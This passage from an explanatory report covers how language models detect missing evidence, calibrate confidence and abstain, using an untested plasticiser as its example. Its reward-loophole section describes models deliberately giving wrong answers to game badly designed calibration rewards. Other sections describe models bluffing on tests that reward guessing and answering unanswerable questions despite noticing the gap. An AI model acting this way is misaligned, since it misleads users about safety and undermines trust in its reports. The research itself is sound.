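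Min and colleagues tested only these small models. The best current models probably rarely miss that a highlights digest leaves things out. They may still struggle when nothing in the text hints at a gap, and other tests provide some evidence on this.

### Noticing what is missing

*AbsenceBench* tests whether models notice removed text by giving them both the original document and the shortened copy. Its 4,302 examples use poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The researchers tested 14 models in 2025 and scored them on a scale that penalises both missed omissions and false reports. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on code.

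Models find inserted text much more easily than missing text. When the researchers inserted foreign lines into poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored nearly 99.5. On the original task, the placeholders improved scores by an average of 35.7%. Extra reasoning improved them by only 7.9%, and the models wrote more text while reasoning than the documents contained.

Those models are now old, and the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed the same 14 in June 2026, so it doesn't show how newer ones do. The benchmark also makes the task artificially easy by supplying the original document. An assistant reading about the plasticiser has no full set of studies to compare the pages with. Even if it spots a gap, it must still decide what it can conclude.

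A more recent study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), is closer to real use. It tested models that check medical notes against consultation transcripts. The study used 500 pairs of notes, each an intact note and a flawed copy, and measured how often the checker scored the flawed copy lower. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the checker did so in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the checker's design. When the flaw was an omission, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would have given 50%.

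Checking improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a specific question about each fact. A single prompt that did this caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the intact ones, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several answers didn't produce a usable checker.

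An assistant checking a source about the plasticiser has no transcript to take its list from, and it may not be able to write a good list itself. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examines how well models review lists of acceptable answers. GPT-5.1, a stronger model than the three in CROWN-QA, readily proposed additions, even to complete lists. But the researchers couldn't distinguish the rate at which it detected real omissions from its false-alarm rate. It was much better at spotting items that didn't belong. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model either, but the result suggests that an assistant should take its checklist from an outside source, such as the studies a regulator requires.

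### When retrieved pages are on topic but not enough

*Sufficient Context* counts retrieved pages as sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from them, and as insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The researchers had people label 115 difficult examples, many with closely related but inadequate material, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced the labels with 93% accuracy. The model was given only the question and the pages, not the right answer, so an assistant could run the same check before replying.

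Retrieval also made models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved pages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is intended, since the pages often contain the answer.

Even when the pages were insufficient, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, partly from what they had learned in training and partly by luck. The researchers therefore decided against withholding an answer in every such case. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. For some models and datasets, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points.

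The case for the simple remedy is stronger when a chemical is untested. "Is this plasticiser safe?" is close to a yes-or-no question, so a model that guesses "yes" may often be right if most plasticisers are harmless. Those guesses would raise its score on an accuracy test, but the user would learn nothing about this particular plasticiser.

Sufficiency is also a weaker standard than coverage. By design, a page can be sufficient even if its answer is wrong, so a shop's claim that its boxes are "completely safe" could count. The study used general-knowledge questions and models from 2024, and it didn't vary whether a source was complete. Its figures therefore provide little evidence of how often current assistants mistake a partial source for a full one.

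### A safety data sheet for the lid

Suppose a pregnant user asks whether anyone has studied a plasticiser's effects on reproduction. The assistant finds the supplier's safety data sheet, which describes the chemical's hazards and how to handle it. The sheet reports a skin irritation test and a test for mutations in bacteria, but doesn't mention reproduction.

A certificate shows how far the sheet can take the assistant:

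| Question | Scope of the question | Scope of the evidence | Does the sheet justify a "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sheet report a study of reproduction? | One sheet | The whole sheet | Yes |
| Does the supplier have such a study? | Everything in the supplier's files | What the supplier chose to put on the sheet | No |
| Has anyone published such a study? | All published research | One supplier's summary | No |

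The easiest mistake is to answer the first question and present it as an answer to the third, for instance by writing "the safety data sheet lists no reproductive effects".

Since most errors in CROWN-QA began with the scope of the evidence, the assistant could copy out the words that establish the sheet's coverage, and enter "unspecified" if it can't find any. Min and colleagues didn't test this, but it would at least give a reader something to check. The assistant should also watch for decoys, such as a mention of a full registration file that might be complete but that the assistant hasn't read. On partial evidence with such a decoy, adding step-by-step reasoning to the certificate lowered Haiku's accuracy by 37.2 percentage points and Qwen's by 29.8, though Gemma's rose by 19.9.

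The assistant can then work through a checklist of harms, as Fox and colleagues did with facts from the transcript. A regulator's data requirements might list skin irritation, mutations, damage from repeated doses, effects on fertility and on development before birth, and cancer. The product sheet covers the first two, so the assistant can search for each of the others separately. It can use the plasticiser's registry number and alternative names as well as the name on the sheet, because a study filed under a synonym is easy to miss.

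If those searches also find nothing, the assistant can say which sources it searched, when, and for what. To say that no study exists, it needs something like a completeness statement, such as a recent review in which an agency describes a thorough search for studies of the plasticiser and reports finding none. Even that covers only studies available up to the date of the search, and perhaps only published ones.

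Even if a complete list of studies showed that no one had studied the plasticiser's effects on reproduction, the assistant would still have to record that harm as unassessed.

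## Measuring and training a model's confidence

A user who hears that nobody has studied the plasticiser may still ask for a best guess, and an assistant might reply that it is 80% sure the plasticiser doesn't damage the liver. Researchers have several ways to get such a number from a language model and several ways to check it.

### Where the number comes from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take the *T*th root for an answer of *T* tokens, which gives 0.85 here. The result depends partly on wording, because answers that mean the same thing, such as "harmless" and "not harmful",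 split the probability between them. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True".

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times. If eight of ten answers call the plasticiser harmless, the confidence is 80%. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. But a model that gives the same false answer all ten times will look certain. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods have this flaw, because they measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. An assistant that always gives the same sentence about approved food packaging would score as highly confident about the lid.

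Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes only one reply and works even when the company hides the model's token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. The stated number matters most to users because they see only the text, but it can change with the phrasing of the request.

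### Three scores

To score a model's confidence, researchers need to know how confident it was in each answer and whether the answer was right. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

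The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is "proper", meaning a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

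Suppose four assistants each answer ten questions about well-studied plasticisers, and each gets seven right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% on five answers, all right; 40% on five, two of them right | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 90% on the right answers, 80% on the wrong ones | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

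No single score is enough to judge an assistant's confidence. The assistant that gives 70% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero, but a user can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The last assistant ranks its answers perfectly, but someone who believed its numbers would accept three wrong answers rated at 80%.

### From early findings to recent models

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues with showing in 2022 that models can sometimes judge their own answers using P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true. In the same year, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that training on human feedback had worsened the model's calibration. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that when models trained this way stated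 their confidence as a number, it was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Stated confidence still tended to be too high.

More recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. Guessing at random among the four options and saying 25% every time would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models at the time.

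A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave a confidence of 25% for these, though they were right more often than that. This is encouraging, but someone who walked past the kiosk knows its colour, unlike the plasticiser's effect on the liver, which nobody knows.

Real cases also make confidence hard to measure. If a model gives a company a 12% chance of default and the company doesn't default, nobody learns whether 12% was right. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating loans, peer reviews, and AI workers that might leak information, so they could calculate the exact probability for every case. Among 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities for peer reviews, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest for loans and leaks. Giving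 models examples with known outcomes didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Luna's average error on peer reviews doubled when it received 50 examples.

Companies rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of them included results on dozens of tests, but none included calibration.

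### Paying a model for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident error gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. A right answer with confidence *c* earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average reward works out as

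*p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it reports 0.7, 0.45 if it reports 0.9, and 0.40 if it reports 1.0. A model that reports its true chance of being right, *p*, scores *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues tried this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs. They deleted none, one or both of those paragraphs and left irrelevant ones in place, much like a search that returns pages on the right topic without the needed study. The model's calibration error was 0.37 after training with the usual reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number only lowered its error to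 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after the usual training and 0.40 before any training. On some sets, the model's confidence in answers that couldn't all be true added up to more than 100%. A developer who trains an assistant this way on trivia shouldn't assume that its confidence about toxicology is reliable.

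### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the reward can backfire badly. Suppose a developer who cares a lot about calibration doubles the Brier penalty, so that a right answer earns 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −2*c*². For any given answer, the model still earns the most on average by reporting its true confidence. But a model with a 30% chance of being right now loses 0.12 on average if it gives its best answer and reports 30% confidence, while it loses nothing if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer earns more on average whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

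Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Their conditions are:

1. The slopes of the two rewards must satisfy *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*)/*c* at every level of confidence. This makes the true chance of being right the best thing to report.
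2. That shared ratio must never be positive, so that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

The original scheme passes because both sides of the equation equal −2 and both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. The doubled penalty meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because at zero confidence the reward is −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

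Tan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions with some source paragraphs deleted, similar to those Damani and colleagues used, and on mathematics problems.

| Reward | Deleted sources, easy | Deleted sources, hard | Mathematics, easy | Mathematics, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
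| Damani scheme | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Doubled penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a model does better to fail deliberately when its chance of success is below 65%. This penalty reduced accuracy more than the doubled penalty did on the questions with deleted sources. Under both penalties, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, as it would if the model were choosing which questions to fail. Some of the model's replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

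On a different set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty barely changed accuracy, and Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when the loophole causes trouble. But a developer can rule out the incentive by checking the three conditions before training.

### Confidence that barely moves

A sound reward can still teach a model very little if the model almost never gives a low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the sampled answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model only on the basis of the outputs it samples, and Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already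 uses it. A model that says 0.95 in 99 out of 100 attempts will therefore be slow to learn that 0.3 would earn a higher reward.

Training Qwen3-8B with the Damani scheme reduced calibration error but didn't improve AUROC. The model had mostly shifted between a few frequently used confidence values until its average confidence was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

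To fix this, they train the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. They have the model answer each question 50 times, then give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 (if the answer is right) or 0 (if it is wrong). For a question the model gets right 20% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.1, so the average target is still 0.2. They train on equal numbers of answers at each target so that the model learns to use the whole scale. The model learns to give its wrong answers low confidence but doesn't learn to imitate the reasoning in them.

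With this preparation, the Damani scheme's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics, but only from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. Confidence scores therefore still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly poorly outside the training subject, and a question about plasticisers would probably fall outside it.

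### Perfectly calibrated ignorance

Even if all these problems were solved, an assistant could be perfectly calibrated without telling users that a chemical is untested. Suppose nobody has tested any of the 1,000 plasticisers in the earlier example, 200 of which can damage the liver, and the assistant says each one is 80% likely to be harmless. If laboratories later tested them all with perfect accuracy, 800 would turn out to be harmless, exactly matching the assistant's estimate. Yet the assistant knew nothing about any individual plasticiser beyond the average for its class.

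Dai and colleagues point out that reporting the overall rate for every case is always calibrated. The Brier score is more demanding. The assistant here scores 0.16, while one with results from the liver test described earlier would score 0.07, so a developer comparing the two would see that the second has better information.

A user looking at a single answer would not. Imagine another 1,000 plasticisers that laboratories have tested thoroughly, with conflicting results, and suppose that 80% of substances with such results are harmless. The assistant says 80% for these too. Its calibration error is again 0, its Brier score 0.16 and its AUROC 0.5, so none of the scores distinguishes the studied plasticisers from the unstudied ones. (This is the difference between a probability and the weight of evidence behind it.)

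Researchers can score an answer only if they know the truth, so they can measure an assistant's calibration on tested substances but not on untested ones. Suppose laboratories mostly test substances they already suspect, so that 40% of tested plasticisers are harmful but only 20% of untested ones are. An assistant that has learned the rate among tested plasticisers will say an untested one is "60% likely to be harmless". This is too pessimistic, since the correct figure is 80%, but researchers won't be able to detect the error until someone runs the tests.

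### Would finer groups help?

One response is to require calibration within smaller groups as well as overall, which computer scientists call multicalibration. Suppose half of the 1,000 untested plasticisers have short side chains and half have long ones, and that 10% of the short-chain group and 30% of the long-chain group are harmful. An assistant that gives every plasticiser an 80% chance of being harmless is calibrated overall but wrong for each group. To be multicalibrated, it has to give 90% for the short-chain group and 70% for the long-chain group.

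Those numbers are more useful, and the method resembles how toxicologists look for closer relatives. But all 1,000 plasticisers are still untested, and a reader can't tell that from "90% likely to be harmless" any more than from 80%. Making "untested" one of the groups would at least catch an assistant that was overconfident about untested substances in general, but it would not change the 80% if that was already the right rate for the group. Whoever sorted the substances would also need to know which were untested, and with that information the assistant could simply tell the user that a substance is untested.

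Small groups are also hard to check. Dai and colleagues measured multicalibration across about 50 overlapping groups in two of their simulations. Even the true probabilities appeared to have some error at every sample size they tried, purely because the outcomes varied by chance. Toxicologists have far fewer tested plasticisers than the simulations had loans.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

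A more ambitious approach is to have the model report where its uncertainty comes from. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance in the world, and epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because more training data would not allow a better prediction than 50%. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

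This can help in some cases. Suppose a well-studied drug gives headaches to a random 20% of patients, while an untested drug has a 20% chance of giving everyone headaches and an 80% chance of giving them to nobody. A patient has a 20% risk with either drug. But if two patients take the studied drug, there is a 32% chance that exactly one gets a headache. With the untested drug, either both get one or neither does.

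*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. Its models predict a range of possible probabilities and give each a weight. For the studied drug, such a model should put all its weight on a probability of 20%. For the untested drug, it should put 80% of its weight on a probability of 0% and 20% on a probability of 100%. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if these predictions match reality on average, the model also correctly separates chance from missing knowledge on average.

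To check the match, they need at least two independent results for each case, such as two doctors' opinions on one X-ray. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) also uses pairs of answers. It trains a model to predict both and measures how much providing one answer changes the model's prediction of the other. The prediction doesn't change if the model has already learned everything it can about the case. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that some cases have only one result, such as a patient's health outcome. An untested plasticiser has no results at all. Dai and colleagues add that with only a few results per case, a model can predict the results well and still be quite wrong about the range of probabilities behind them.

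### What happens in language models

Researchers have had little success separating the two kinds of uncertainty using a language model's answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that the spread of a model's answers can't show which kind is present. Suppose a model names each of two medicines half the time. The spread is the same whether both are equally good answers and the model is exactly right, or only one is correct and the model is missing something important.

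Tomov and colleagues tested common methods for estimating uncertainty on questions with one right answer and on questions with several. They measured how often a method gave the higher uncertainty to the question where the model's knowledge was worse, so random guessing would score 0.5. For one model, Gemma 3-12B, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on questions with one answer but only 0.55 and 0.66 on two sets of questions with several. Methods that examined the model's internal activity or compared different models also did poorly on questions with several answers. The team estimated the right mix of answers by counting how often facts appear in Wikipedia, which is a rough guide, but their mathematical result doesn't depend on it.

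*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of uncertainty using 539 sets of matched questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. Methods for measuring uncertainty that worked well on the single-answer questions often got worse or became misleading on the others, and no method was consistently best. The three small models tested almost never asked for the missing detail, and instead picked an interpretation and answered that. "Is this plasticiser safe?" also lacks details, such as which harm and what dose, so some of an assistant's uncertainty may come from the question itself.

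Newer proposals try to avoid these problems. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures a question's ambiguity from the different ways of reading it, not from the model's answers, which also reflect what the model doesn't know. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that the two traditional categories of uncertainty contradict each other in open-ended conversation, and replaces them with ambiguous input, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness in how it picks words.

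Even a perfect method of this kind would not show whether a model is unsure about a plasticiser because it never learned of a published study or because no study exists. Both count as epistemic uncertainty, or as a gap in the model's knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval or further training for epistemic uncertainty. That would work if the model had missed a published study, but there is no study to retrieve for the plasticiser in the lid.

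### Confidence in a different claim

An assistant could instead estimate separately whether anyone has studied the risk. The question "Has anyone published an adequate study of this plasticiser's effects on the liver?" has a right answer, so researchers can score an assistant's confidence in its answer, at least for substances whose literature an agency has searched thoroughly. They could also train the assistant with the Damani scheme, under which an assistant that is 70% sure no study exists gets its highest expected score by saying 70%. The user would then get two probabilities, one that a study exists and one that the plasticiser is harmless.

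Training on the safety question alone is riskier. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the necessary information should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with near-zero confidence. In their experiments, they assume that every question has a definite right answer and count "Unknown" as wrong. Under such a reward, an assistant would get nothing for correctly replying that nobody knows whether the plasticiser is safe.

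## Getting a model to withhold a verdict

Most tests that developers use to compare language models have the same flaw as that reward. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" scores no better than a mistake. OpenAI looked at ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

On such a test, a model never loses points by guessing. Suppose a question asks what year a chemist first made the lid's plasticiser, and the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.05 points on average, and abstaining earns nothing. OpenAI argues that developers who aim for high scores therefore end up with models that bluff, as students do in exams.

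### A penalty for wrong answers

OpenAI's remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test-maker picks a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

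The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence *p* is greater than the threshold *t*, so the model should answer above *t* and abstain below it. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, so it should abstain.

| Chance of being right | *t* = 0 (no penalty) | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
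|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(OpenAI's paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

If the test-maker keeps the threshold secret, a bold model will score higher on some tests and a cautious one on others. If the question states the threshold, one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm the answer does, but OpenAI considers this impractical because the harm differs between problems and users.

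Like a calibration score, the rule doesn't depend on where a probability comes from. If 95% of plasticisers were harmless, a model that called the untested one in the lid harmless at *t* = 0.9 would have an expected gain of half a point. To test whether models abstain when they should, researchers use questions they know a model should decline to answer.

### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not try to answer as asked. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training or depend on personal opinion. Others lack a necessary detail or leave it unclear what the user wants. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

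Models declined nearly every question in one collection of known unknowns, but almost none in a medical set called MediQ. Bigger models were hardly better, and Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as with 405 billion. Models did best on the "answer unknown" group, which includes the plasticiser question. This is mildly encouraging, but a question about an obscure chemical looks much like one that has an answer.

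More surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% worse on average after reasoning training, even on mathematics and science. They compared two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. Letting one of the reasoning models write longer working produced more right answers, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Reasoning training may weaken abstention because it usually rewards right answers to problems that all have one.

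Two pairs of models are a small sample, but later work found a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered ordinary questions. They also tended to write more when a question had no answer, whereas 83 human volunteers spent about as long on these questions as on the others.

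### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

When a reasoning model answers an unanswerable question, it has often already noticed that the question can't be answered. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open models mathematics problems in which a condition was missing, ambiguous or unrealistic. The instructions told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The best model did so for 54% of the problems and the worst for 17%. In the other cases, the models either invented the missing detail or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

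Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and demanded an answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, the model could correctly reply "I don't know". It could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, although the request for an explanation implied that something was wrong.

In a second test, which avoided that hint, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only a model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. So the models' internal activity carried information about solvability, though a classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses it.

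In an example from *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026), a payphone call lasts 36 minutes and the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the problem never states the opening rate. A model typically notes this within a few sentences, then assumes a rate and gives an exact price. When the small model Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing fact in its reasoning, it still gave an answer more than 40% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that their models spotted what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning.

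An assistant could do the same with the lid. It might note in its reasoning that none of the retrieved pages reports a toxicity study, but still call the plasticiser safe in its answer. A developer who can read the reasoning could check for this.

### What current models do

Those experiments used open models, most of them small. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. Both versions offered the option to abstain.

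| Model | Abstained when the right answer was there | Abstained when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. How often a model abstained depended far more on the model than on whether a right answer was available.

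Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a mistake. That seems harsh, because a model that doesn't know an obscure fact about the Arctic should abstain in both versions. When Astra did answer, it was right 54% of the time across the two versions, compared with 26% to 38% for the others, so its caution did go with more reliable answers. (Language models wrote the questions and no expert checked them, so some of the "right" answers may be wrong.)

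Signs of progress are clearer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is OpenAI's rule with *t* = 0.5. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and scores 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong and it declines about 9% of the questions. On earlier leaderboards from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 got 67% right and scored 43, and GPT-5.5 got 57% right and scored 20. GPT-5.5 therefore declined about 14% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 27% for Fable 5.1 and 43% for Fable 5.2.

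Even so, the same answers from Fable 5.2 would score about −29 at *t* = 0.9, while a model that always said "I don't know" would score 0. Fable 5.2 might well abstain more if the question stated the higher penalty.

### Prompts and thresholds

The easiest way to make a model abstain is to instruct it to. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a strongly worded instruction raised GPT-5's rate of correct abstention on one set of questions about images from 4.9% to 37.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.2% to 41.5%. Both models still answered most of the unanswerable questions. A prompt can also make a model abstain more often without making it better at judging when to abstain. The instruction to say "unknown" if unsure had this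 effect on Qwen in the tests of source coverage.

Another option is to let the model answer, then have separate software withhold the answer if the model's confidence score is below a threshold. The developer can raise the threshold for medical questions and lower it for trivia without retraining anything. The weak point is the confidence score, since even a high threshold won't catch wrong answers that also score high.

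Researchers comparing thresholds with other methods have to hold constant the share of questions answered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, explain why with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so the first isn't necessarily more careful.

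In experiments with three small models and three sets of factual questions, the best threshold method used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. About 85% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Withholding 300 of 1,000 answers would prevent about 254 mistakes and lose about 46 right answers.

Conformal methods set the threshold so that the error rate has a mathematically guaranteed upper limit. Suppose a developer has 999 questions with known answers and finds the lowest threshold at which the model gives at most 49 wrong answers. If a new question comes from the same source, the chance that the model answers it wrongly is on average at most (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 5%. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2024 method of this kind by Yadkori and colleagues, which relies on agreement between repeated answers.

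The guarantee doesn't limit how many right answers the model withholds. If its confidence score were useless, the model could still meet the 5% limit by declining to answer almost every question. The guarantee also fails if the new question differs in kind from the 999 questions. Nobody can assemble 999 untested plasticisers with known toxicity, so the guarantee can't cover the plasticiser in the lid.

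### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to abstain. In R-Tuning, they ask the model a large set of questions, relabel those it gets wrong with "I don't know", and train it on the result. The model then needs no extra software, but the labels are based on what it knew before this training and go out of date as it changes. Zhang and colleagues found that when R-Tuning and a simple threshold each answered about 43 questions in 100 on average, R-Tuning got 31 right and the threshold got 34.

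Li and Gu instead trained Qwen3 models to behave as if they had been given a two-sentence prompt telling them to answer if they could and abstain if they couldn't. The training used a single question, the payphone problem. Afterward, the two larger models abstained more reliably than they had with the prompt, even on history and graduate-level science questions, but they also declined about 3% of the questions they should have answered.

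Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. TruthRL, for example, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is again OpenAI's rule with *t* = 0.5. At the same answer rate, TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model did with a threshold. But Zhang and colleagues showed that TruthRL was no better than the best threshold method at choosing what to withhold; its advantage came from learning to answer better. When they trained a model purely for accuracy and then added a threshold, 26.0% of its answers were wrong, compared with 27.4% for TruthRL.

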